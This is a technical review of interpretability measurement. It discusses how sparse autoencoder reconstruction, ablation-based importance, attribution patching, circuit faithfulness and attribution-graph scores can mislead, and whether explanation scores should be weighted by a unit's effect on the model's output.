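The choice of baseline matters much less when researchers compare SAEs at the same layer of the same model. The original and damaged losses are the same for every SAE, so loss recovered depends only on $L_{\text{SAE}}$, and every baseline ranks the SAEs in the same order. When researchers compare SAEs across layers or models, the damaged loss also changes, so different baselines can rank the SAEs differently.

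Reconstruction metrics are also unusually precise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four variants of one SAE design, with three training runs for each, and tested them at ten points during training. Only seven of 34 metrics could confidently distinguish differences between variants from chance differences between runs. Those seven included the four core reconstruction metrics but not the automated explanation score.

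But two SAEs can reconstruct a model about equally well with very different features. In one comparison, Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAE, whose directions had to stay near their random starting points, explained 79% of the variance, while a fully trained SAE explained 85%. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) found that a short final stage of training on the model's output removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss that SAEs cause, but improved some other test results and worsened others.

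Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction at a given level of sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". They trained more than 200 SAEs and found that the Matryoshka design recovered slightly less loss than its main competitors but, at the usual levels of sparsity, was the best at detecting individual concepts and keeping them separate. A researcher who chose by loss recovered alone would have rejected it.

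## How reliably can a unit's importance be measured?

An importance-weighted score is only as reliable as its weights, and ablation can give the same unit very different weights. The weight depends on what replaces the unit's activation, whether other units can do the same job, which tokens the researcher tests and what counts as an effect.

### What replaces the activation?

Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $M_i(x,a)$ its output when a researcher sets the activation of unit $i$ to $a$. The unit's importance is the average increase in loss:

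$$m_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M_i(x,a)) - L(M(x))\big].$$

The methods differ in their choice of $a$. Below, $A_i(x)$ is the unit's normal activation on $x$, and $x'$ is another input drawn at random.

| Method | Value of $a$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What if the unit were switched off? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[A_i(x')]$ | What if the unit always gave its average output? |
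| Resampling | $A_i(x')$ | What if the unit responded to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | $A_i(x^*)$, where $x^*$ differs from $x$ only in one detail, such as a name | Does the model use this unit to track that detail? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How well can the model do without information from the unit? |

Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. It carries no information about the input, so mean ablation and resampling change nothing. Zero ablation could still hurt the network's performance a lot, because the later layers were trained with that 5 always present.

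Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that ablating a unit deletes the information it carries but can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the unit contributed, so they proposed optimal ablation to minimize spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to the store, Mary gives someone an apple, and the model has to supply "John". For the median attention head or layer of neurons, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage from the three common methods came from the value they inserted rather than the information they removed.

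The choice of ablation method also changed which parts looked important. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice of ablation method should matter less for most SAE features. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, with an activation of 10, its mean is 0.01, so zero and mean ablation are almost the same. Resampling from random tokens would also insert a zero 999 times in a thousand. The methods can differ much more for dense features and for neurons that are rarely zero.

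### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating every unit separately takes one run of the model per unit. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion separate neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects with *attribution patching*:

$$\hat I_i = \big(A_i(x^*) - A_i(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i}\bigg|_{x}.$$

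One way to estimate a unit's importance is to multiply the change in its activation by the rate at which the loss responds to a very small change in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every unit at once. The estimate is accurate if the loss keeps changing at that rate all the way to the new activation.

A gradient often gives a poor estimate of the effect of removing a unit. Suppose a unit with activation $a$ controls an attention weight equal to $1/(1+e^{-a})$. At $a=6$ the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Extrapolating from that slope gives a drop of 0.015 when $a$ is set to 0, but the true drop is 0.498. The gradient understates the unit's importance because the unit is so strongly active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a common remedy, which is to average the gradient over several points between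 the original activation and its replacement.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates of each part's effect with the effects measured by real interventions, for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important parts, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate.

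They traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change, and corrected for it by adding a term for the curvature of the loss. In GPT-2, on a task like the one with Mary and John, a five-step version of this correction cut the error from 18% to 3%. On factual questions in Gemma 2 9B, it cut the error only from 61% to 57%.

Kramár and colleagues use the gradient to shortlist units, then test them with real interventions. This removes units whose importance the gradient overestimated, but a unit whose importance it underestimated may never be shortlisted. They therefore also intervene on random groups of the remaining units to bound the size of any missed effect.

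### When two units do the same job

Suppose units A and B each output 1 when a sentence is a question, and a model adds a question mark if their outputs sum to at least 1.

| Units removed | Sum | Question mark? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

Suppose a model can do a task with either unit A or unit B, but fails if both are removed. Ablating one unit at a time then gives A and B an importance of 0. If each has an explanation score of 0.3, and a third unit, C, has a score of 0.9 and an importance of 0.1, the importance-weighted score is 0.9, because C has all the weight. But if removing A and B together has an effect of 1, and the effect is divided equally between them, each has an importance of 0.5. The weighted score then falls to $(0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0.3+0.1\times0.9)/1.1$, or about 0.35.

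More data on single units may not solve this. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that a backup unit and an irrelevant one can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone. Telling them apart requires removing the unit that the backup would replace.

If one unit adds 1 to a total and another subtracts 1, removing either one changes the total, but removing both does not. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) counts both units as important in such a case, because under its definition, removing any combination of the unimportant parts must preserve the output, not just removing all of them together.

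Redundancy is common in real networks, but its extent varies. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models shown images that conflict with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 attention heads changed some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of these cases, ablating any one head alone left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Ablating one head still reduced the model's preference for its original answer, so a measure that counts only changed answers would have missed this smaller effect.

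The effect of removing units can also vary between the layers of one model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed groups of neurons from OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses eight such groups per token in each layer. Removing seven of the eight raised the average loss by less than 0.083 in the tested layers from 0 to 9, but removing two in layer 15 raised it by 0.155.

Not every part has a backup, though. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit (a small set of parts and connections) that each of four models uses for the concept of animacy. A second search found no strong, compact replacement in any of them, although it could have missed one that was more spread out.

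### When later layers compensate

Later layers can also change what they do in response to an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one layer at a time and measured the top answer's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late layers of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

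If compensation always restored 70%, it wouldn't affect an importance-weighted score, which depends only on relative importance. The trouble is that compensation is uneven. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total change in the logit of the correct token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's *direct effect*, the amount that its own output adds to that logit. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

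The amount of repair differed between heads, and for the same head it varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Uneven repair can reverse a ranking. The head in the example has an ablation effect of 0.2, so it would rank below a head with a direct effect of 0.3 and no repair.

Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than backup. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes that size smaller, so dividing by it amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair.

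Ablation still correctly measures how much worse the model does without the part. But it can understate what the part does in the intact model, which is what someone trying to understand that model needs to know. Neither study tested SAE features, so it's unclear how much compensation distorts measurements of their importance.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose ablating a unit raises the loss by 0.4 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half. Its average effect is 0, the same as for a unit that does nothing. Kramár and colleagues measure how much of a unit's effect disappears in this way with a *cancellation ratio*,

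$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum_x I_i(x)\big|}{\sum_x |I_i(x)|},$$

where $I_i(x)$ is the effect on input $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. They found that cancellation is frequent, so they average the sizes of the effects and ignore the signs.

Negative effects are also common for SAE features. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, ablated features and recorded the change in the probability of the token the model had ranked first. In 46% of the measurements, the effect was negative, meaning that the ablation raised that token's probability.

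The signed average measures the unit's net contribution to performance, while the average size measures its influence on the output, whether helpful or harmful. Even the average size can be small when a unit has a large effect on one class of input, as with the AlexNet unit for beds. Dropping the sign also means that random disturbances no longer cancel. If resampling randomly raises or lowers the loss by 0.05, a useless unit gets an importance of 0.05. Averaging over several replacement values for each input before dropping the sign would reduce this error.

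### The SAE chooses where its features are tested

Noël mainly examines where in a text to measure a feature's effect. An SAE feature may be active on hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the one where it is most active. But the activations come from the SAE, so with a different SAE they might test the same feature on a different token.

To find out how much this matters, Noël trained six SAEs on the same 12 million tokens, first for Gemma 2 2B and then for Gemma 3 1B. All six started from the same random values, so that feature 500, say, had the same starting point in each. One SAE was a standard version. The others each changed one thing:

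- a limit on how far the features' directions could move from their starting points (two SAEs, with a looser and a tighter limit)
- a learning rate ten times lower
- 41 active features per token instead of 82
- a different order of the training text

Noël then ablated features by subtracting their contribution from the model's activations, and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after. On 384 passages, two SAEs had the same top token for 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 and 11.3% in Gemma 3. Choosing at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5% in Gemma 2. Researchers who compared a feature across two SAEs would therefore usually be comparing different tokens, even though the SAEs agreed more often than chance.

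Next, Noël calculated how much of the variation in the effects was *feature-by-SAE variance*. This is the part that arises when one feature matters more in the first SAE and another matters more in the second, as opposed to some features mattering more in all six. He calculated it with each SAE using its own top tokens, and again with all six using the same tokens:

| Model | Features compared | Each SAE's own top tokens | Same tokens for all six |
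|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The 0.0% means a value too small to detect, not exactly zero. Most of the apparent disagreement between SAEs over which features matter came from testing them in different places. Noël withdrew the conclusion in an earlier version of the paper that causal importance is not a property of the feature, because the experiment behind it used tokens selected separately for each SAE.

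Noël used only shared tokens on which the feature was active in all six SAEs, and gave priority to those where even the weakest of the six activations was strong. That might favor agreement, so Noël repeated the analysis with a less selective rule. The result stayed at 0.0% for Gemma 2 but rose to 6.3% for Gemma 3. Some of the improvement in Gemma 3 therefore came from the choice of tokens.

More text made the problem worse, since there were more tokens that could be the top one. With 1,536 passages, the SAEs had the same top token for only 10.0% of features in Gemma 2 and 9.4% in Gemma 3. Noël also matched features with similar directions across six SAEs that Google had released for Gemma 2. The top token was the same for 30% to 48% of the matched features, depending on the pair of SAEs.

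The experiment covers only two models from one family, with small SAEs. The comparison also had to leave out features that were never active on the same tokens in all six. Those features were less consistent, so the problem may be larger for SAE features in general.

Another of Noël's figures matters more for weighting explanations. In the data from the earlier version, 67.4% of the variance was between tokens for the same feature in the same SAE. The effect varied greatly even among a feature's strongest activations, and position in the text and strength of activation explained almost none of this. Measuring a feature's importance at one token therefore gives only one sample from a very wide range.

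Using the same token for every SAE makes the comparison fair, but that token may not be representative. A feature's contribution to the model's average loss can be measured without choosing a token, by ablating the feature wherever it is active and averaging the change in loss over the whole text. This may change the ranking a lot. Suppose one feature is active on 1% of tokens and ablating it raises the loss by 0.01 on each of them, while another is active on one token in 100,000 and ablating it raises the loss there by 0.5. The second looks fifty times as important when each is measured at its top token, but the first is twenty times as important when the effect is averaged over all text.

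### Two ablation benchmarks that failed

Unreliable measurements also affect standard benchmarks. Chanin tested SAEBench in three ways. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. He also compared the scores of 35 SAEs with their true quality on artificial activations built from known features. Finally, he tracked scores during training to see whether they rose and could be used to tell SAEs apart.

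Two metrics based on ablation did badly. *Targeted probe perturbation* starts with simple classifiers that each recognize one class, such as a profession. It ablates the features that matter most to one classifier and checks whether this harms that classifier more than the others. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

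| Test | Targeted probe perturbation | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of one SAE | 0.094 (50 features ablated) | 0.174 (10 features ablated) |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| Correlation with true quality, 10 features ablated | −0.03 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with true quality, 500 features ablated | 0.60 | −0.64 |
| Change during training, 500 features ablated | Fell | Fell |

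True quality here means how closely the SAE's directions match the known ones. The 0.60 correlation for targeted probe perturbation is weaker evidence for the metric than it looks, because the correlation was higher, at 0.71, for known features that the SAEs were too small to include. Spurious correlation removal scored a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even with only 10 features ablated. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

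These failures don't discredit ablation in general, because both metrics ablate groups of features and measure the damage to separately trained classifiers, not to the model's own predictions. RAVEL's disentanglement score, another SAEBench metric that intervenes on features, varied by only about 0.2% between seeds, although Chanin couldn't check it against known features.

### What a reported importance has to state

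A figure for a unit's importance needs at least four pieces of information before anyone can compare it with another or use it as a weight:

- **Kind of ablation:** what replaced the activation, whether the figure is a gradient estimate, and whether the researcher removed the unit alone or with others.
- **Inputs:** which collection of text or images, and how any replacement inputs were chosen.
- **Position:** at which tokens the researcher changed the activation and measured the effect, how many there were, and whether the SAE under test selected them.
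- **Outcome:** loss, KL divergence, the probability of one token or the share of changed answers, and whether the average keeps the signs.

Measured importance also depends on whether the effect is rescaled. Noël compared the rarest tenth of an SAE's features with similarly rare features from an untrained SAE. Ablating the trained features typically had about 0.7 times the effect of ablating the untrained ones, but about 1.7 times the effect once he divided by the size of the change that each ablation made to the model's activations. He recommends reporting the rescaled figure. The raw effect seems more suitable for weighting explanations, because how strongly a feature is active is part of what it contributes.

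Most papers leave out some of this information. Noël checked five papers that ablate single SAE features, and four didn't state the position in the sections he reviewed. The 8% figure for the French neuron came with all four pieces.

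## Should explanations be weighted by a unit's effect on the model's output?

Since a plain average of explanation scores ignores importance, the obvious remedy is to put importance into the calculation. Researchers can do this at several stages:

| Stage | What researchers do |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Score units as usual, then count each score in proportion to the unit's importance |
| Sampling | Draw the units to be scored with a probability proportional to their importance |
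| Selection | Find the units with the largest effect on some task and explain only those |
| Training | Train the dictionary to find parts that the model's output depends on |

Weighted averaging and weighted sampling aim at the same number. If researchers draw unit $i$ with probability $p_i = m_i/\sum_j m_j$, the expected score of a draw is

$$\sum_i p_i s_i = \frac{\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i},$$

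which is the importance-weighted score. But sampling by importance is much more precise when a few units carry most of the importance. A weighted average over a uniform sample of $n$ units is only about as precise as a plain average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(\sigma_m/\bar m)^2}$$

units. If the standard deviation of importance is ten times its mean, a uniform sample of 100 units is worth about one. Researchers therefore can't repair an existing study of 100 random features just by reweighting its scores.

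To sample units by importance, researchers need an importance value for every unit in advance. Instead of ablating every unit to get these values, they could draw units in proportion to a gradient estimate $q_i$, ablate only those units to measure their importance $m_i$, and weight each score by $m_i/q_i$ to correct for errors in the estimate. They would still miss important units whose estimates are close to zero.

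Nobody seems to have published an explanation score for a language model that weights each description's score by the unit's measured effect on the output, across a representative set of units. If one exists, it isn't in common use. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's test on GPT-2 small, which ran the model on activations predicted from descriptions. In that test, a bad description harms the model's output more if the model depends on the unit. Most other work that considers importance uses it in selection and training.

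### Explaining the units that matter for a task

A *circuit* is a small set of units and connections said to carry out one behavior. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from SAE features in Pythia-70M. One of its tasks was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "The teacher" and "are" after "The teachers".

They chose features by their *indirect effect*. Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a feature with activation $a$, the indirect effect is

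$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $x_{\text{clean}}$ is "The teacher" and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the feature's activation on "The teachers". If the feature tracks plural subjects, copying in its activation from the plural sentence should push the model toward "are".

Marks and colleagues estimated these effects by averaging gradients at ten points between the two activations, and kept every feature whose effect, positive or negative, exceeded a threshold in size. They also treated the SAE's reconstruction errors as nodes, so a circuit can contain parts that no feature covers.

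They then asked machine learning researchers to rate how interpretable various units were, from 0 to 100. The researchers came from an online group for people interested in AI safety.

| Units | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| The 30 with the largest effect on a classifier of professions | 81.5 | 36.0 |

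The SAE features with the largest effects were easier to interpret than random ones, which is the opposite of what the complaint predicts. An unweighted average would therefore understate how well people understand the features that matter for these tasks. Neurons with large effects were about as easy to interpret as random neurons.

The comparison probably favors the features in the circuits, though. Raters saw the text that activates each feature and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when it was ablated. A feature with a large effect on a narrow task is likely to have a clearer list of these tokens. The tasks also involve concepts that already have names, such as plural nouns and nursing, so the features that matter for them should be easy to name. A task without such concepts might give a different result.

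Explanations of selected units can be useful even if they cover little of the model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, it predicted the profession correctly 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A person then reviewed the features with large effects and removed those related to gender. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier without those features raised its accuracy to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

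This method, called SHIFT, would not have worked if the important features had been unreadable. When Marks and colleagues removed neurons instead, accuracy reached only 75.5%, even though they chose the neurons using balanced data.

### How much of the task does a circuit explain?

*Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behavior on a task. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes an early version by Wang and others, which requires the difference between the circuit's performance and the model's to be small. Marks and colleagues express it as a share:

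$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's average result on the task, $m(C)$ is the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But to keep the labeling manageable for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, and this circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of its nodes were reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. Removing the residual stream errors from the circuits severely disrupted the model.

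A faithful circuit can still leave out a mechanism. Suppose units A and B can each do a task alone. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, but so does the rest of the model, because it contains B. Marks and colleagues therefore also test *completeness*, by checking that everything outside the circuit has a faithfulness close to 0. They eliminated the model's performance on agreement by ablating only a few features, whereas doing so with neurons took hundreds.

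Finding all the components behind a behavior can require more than one kind of intervention. If either component A or component B is enough to produce the behavior, corrupting A alone doesn't change it, because B still works, but restoring A alone in a run where both are corrupted brings the behavior back. If the task needs both components, corrupting A breaks the behavior, and restoring A alone doesn't repair it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines the two interventions to find circuits that are both faithful and complete.

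### Easy tasks and convenient ablations

Circuit researchers may choose tasks their methods handle well, which would bring back the bias toward easy parts of the network. Marks and colleagues also ran an automatic search that found thousands of behaviors, but it used only tokens that Pythia-70M predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment (probabilities above about 90% or 74%). The search also dropped tokens that the model could have predicted by copying an earlier pair of words. The resulting circuits therefore cover predictions that are easy for a small model and leave out its mistakes and uncertain guesses.

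Faithfulness also depends on the ablation. Marks and colleagues replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average at the same position in the task's own sentences. Those sentences all have the same structure, so the averages still contain the information that a verb comes next. The circuit has to supply only what varies between sentences, such as whether the subject is plural. With averages from ordinary web text, it would also have to supply the sentence structure. Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb is 4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0 with either set of averages. If the same circuit gives 3 with task averages and 1 with web averages, its faithfulness is 75% in the first case and 25% in the second.

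Miller and others (2024) found that seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation have a large effect on faithfulness, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

The 2025 benchmark MIB deals with a different arbitrary choice, the size of the circuit. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model's connections, it reports approximations of

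$$\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

The left integral rewards circuits that do the task well, and the right one penalizes any departure from the full model. They can rank circuits differently because a circuit that omits parts working against the right answer can outperform the full model, with a faithfulness above 1. A researcher who wants to explain the model should care about this departure, since the omitted parts belong to the model too.

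An average can also hide large differences on single inputs. If the model's preference is 3 on each of two sentences and the circuit's is 6 on one and 0 on the other, the averages match. The result also depends on how much of the output the researchers check. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of its output distribution. A test of only the top few tokens could therefore give a high score to a circuit that leaves out most of the later computation.

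### Weighting the unexplained parts by influence

Ameisen and colleagues came closer to weighting everything active on a prompt. They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

For a given prompt, they then build an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs, and *error nodes*, which represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Each edge measures how much one node directly contributes to a later one.

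To find out how much a node matters, they ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. Let $A_{ts}$ be the resulting share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$. Adding up the effects along paths of every length gives

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

A node's *influence* is its entry in $B$ for the output, averaged over the likely outputs according to their probabilities.

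The *completeness score* is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence. (Despite the name, it isn't the completeness test for circuits.) If $w_t$ is the influence of node $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes,

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t},$$

where $t$ runs over features and outputs, and each output's weight is its probability. The *replacement score* counts only paths that avoid error nodes all the way:

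$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{tokens}} w_s}{\sum_{\text{tokens}} w_s + \sum_{\text{errors}} w_s}.$$

Suppose we trace a path backward from the output, choosing an input at each step with a probability equal to its share. Every path ends at either a token or an error node, and the replacement score is the probability that it ends at a token.

For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores in the 18-layer model:

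| Transcoder, with 10 million features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. If 80% of each node's input is explained, a path of $k$ steps avoids every error node with a probability of about $0.8^k$. The cross-layer scores fit a path of about 2.2 steps, and the per-layer scores fit one of about 4. Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, respectively, on another prompt. So the two transcoders explain nearly the same share of each node's input, but the per-layer one has longer paths.

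For the same reason, scores for different prompts may not be comparable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computed both scores for 300 conversations and found that they rise with conversation length, for reasons that are still unclear.

Influence is concentrated in a small part of the graph. In a graph for a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27, counting everything removed as error.

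Influence also tracks real effects fairly well. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and recorded the change in the model's output. Influence predicted these changes better than activation strength did. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the effect measured by ablation was 0.72.

### A weighted score for any feature, explained or not

These scores weight the unexplained parts by importance, but like loss recovered, they count every feature as explained, even if no one can say what it does. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that keeping all of the model's own neurons would give a replacement score of 1.0, because there would be no error.

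Higher replacement and completeness scores don't have to mean better understanding. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a transcoder for the open model Qwen3-8B choose how many features to use in each layer, up to a fixed total. The transcoder used more features in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, and this raised both scores. The increase means that features account for more of the computation, which doesn't make them easier to describe.

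*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) makes the scores stricter. It keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 95% of the influence, typically 200 to 700 of the original 600 to 5,000. It then groups these features by concept and counts only influence that passes through grouped features. This is close to importance-weighted coverage, although group membership is binary and doesn't show how accurate the group's label is.

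A further step would be to use each feature's explanation score $s_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{features}} w_i s_i}{\sum_{\text{features}} w_i + \sum_{\text{errors}} w_i}.$$

If features hold 80% of the influence in this sum and their influence-weighted explanation score is 0.6, the result is 0.48. Ameisen and colleagues measured both the features' share of influence and, using language models, how interpretable the features were, but they reported the two separately.

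Such a score would still miss some of the computation. The graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features that are active after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". Such a graph would still get a perfect score if it were error-free, because the missing computation has no nodes.

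Weighting by influence would also make researchers account for easy but important parts of the network that they now leave out because they are dull. When Ameisen and colleagues draw simplified diagrams of how a model adds two numbers, they omit features that mean roughly "this is a math problem". They call such features "boring" but necessary, so they deliberately don't measure how much of the behavior the diagrams explain.

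### Training the dictionary to find what matters

An ordinary SAE learns to keep its reconstruction $\hat x$ close to the original activations $x$, whether or not the model uses the part it reconstructs. In 2024, Braun and others proposed *end-to-end SAEs*, which learn from the model's output instead. In simplified form, the two training losses are

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda S \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big) + \lambda S,$$

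where $S$ is a penalty for using many features, $\lambda$ sets its strength, and $p(x)$ is the model's prediction when it continues from activations $x$. An end-to-end SAE has no reason to spend features on a direction that doesn't affect the prediction, however much the activations vary along it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that ordinary training wastes some capacity in this way. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most strongly active neurons and trained a single linear map to correct the result. This method reconstructed the activations much less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behavior.

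They also found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the models they tested, these features accounted for around half of all feature activations. These features matched the original layer's response to small input changes better than other features did, and were more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a new transcoder. The neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the neurons' weaker activations were harder to interpret.

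An SAE trained on the model's output may produce activations that lead to the right prediction by a route the model doesn't normally use. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that transcoders trained end to end tended to overfit, doing well on the measure they were trained on and worse on others. A language model also rated their features less coherent than those of transcoders trained layer by layer.

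### Learning which parts are necessary

*Parameter decomposition* splits up a model's weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

For each input, a small extra network gives every subcomponent a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues call this number causal importance, but it measures whether the subcomponent is necessary on that input, not how much the loss would rise without it. During training, they multiply each subcomponent by

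$$g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g_c = 1$ always stays intact, while one with $g_c = 0$ can be ablated by any amount. Training keeps the output close to the original model's and also penalizes high values of $g_c$. The decomposition therefore has to find parts of which only a few are necessary on any one input, and the rest must be removable in any combination.

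Bushnaq and colleagues tested this method on small artificial networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered all of the mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, using both random ablations and ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and an average of 205 of them were necessary at each token.

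The results depend on how thoroughly the researchers remove the unnecessary parts:

| What they kept | Loss | Equivalent share of the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest ablated by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with a value above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with a value above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

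The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. Ablations chosen to be harmful did much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, and 25 after 160 steps. Ablating certain combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts therefore changes the predictions substantially, although some sensitivity to such an extreme test may be acceptable.

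The researchers used intruder detection, the odd-one-out test, to test how coherent the subcomponents were. Scores improved greatly when they ignored all values of $g_c$ below 0.1. Dropping subcomponents wherever their value was that low raised the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. In this model, the activity that was hard to interpret mostly had little effect on the loss. This may be partly because low values are noise from the extra network that predicts them, but either way it is the opposite of the complaint that the easy parts are the unimportant ones.

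The method can also explain parts that are nearly always necessary, which are hard to explain by describing when they are active. Two subcomponents in one attention layer were necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so "active almost everywhere" would fit both and be nearly useless. Studying their interaction showed that together they make the model attend to recent tokens. Of the subcomponents on one side of that interaction, only the one from this pair greatly reduced this attention when ablated.

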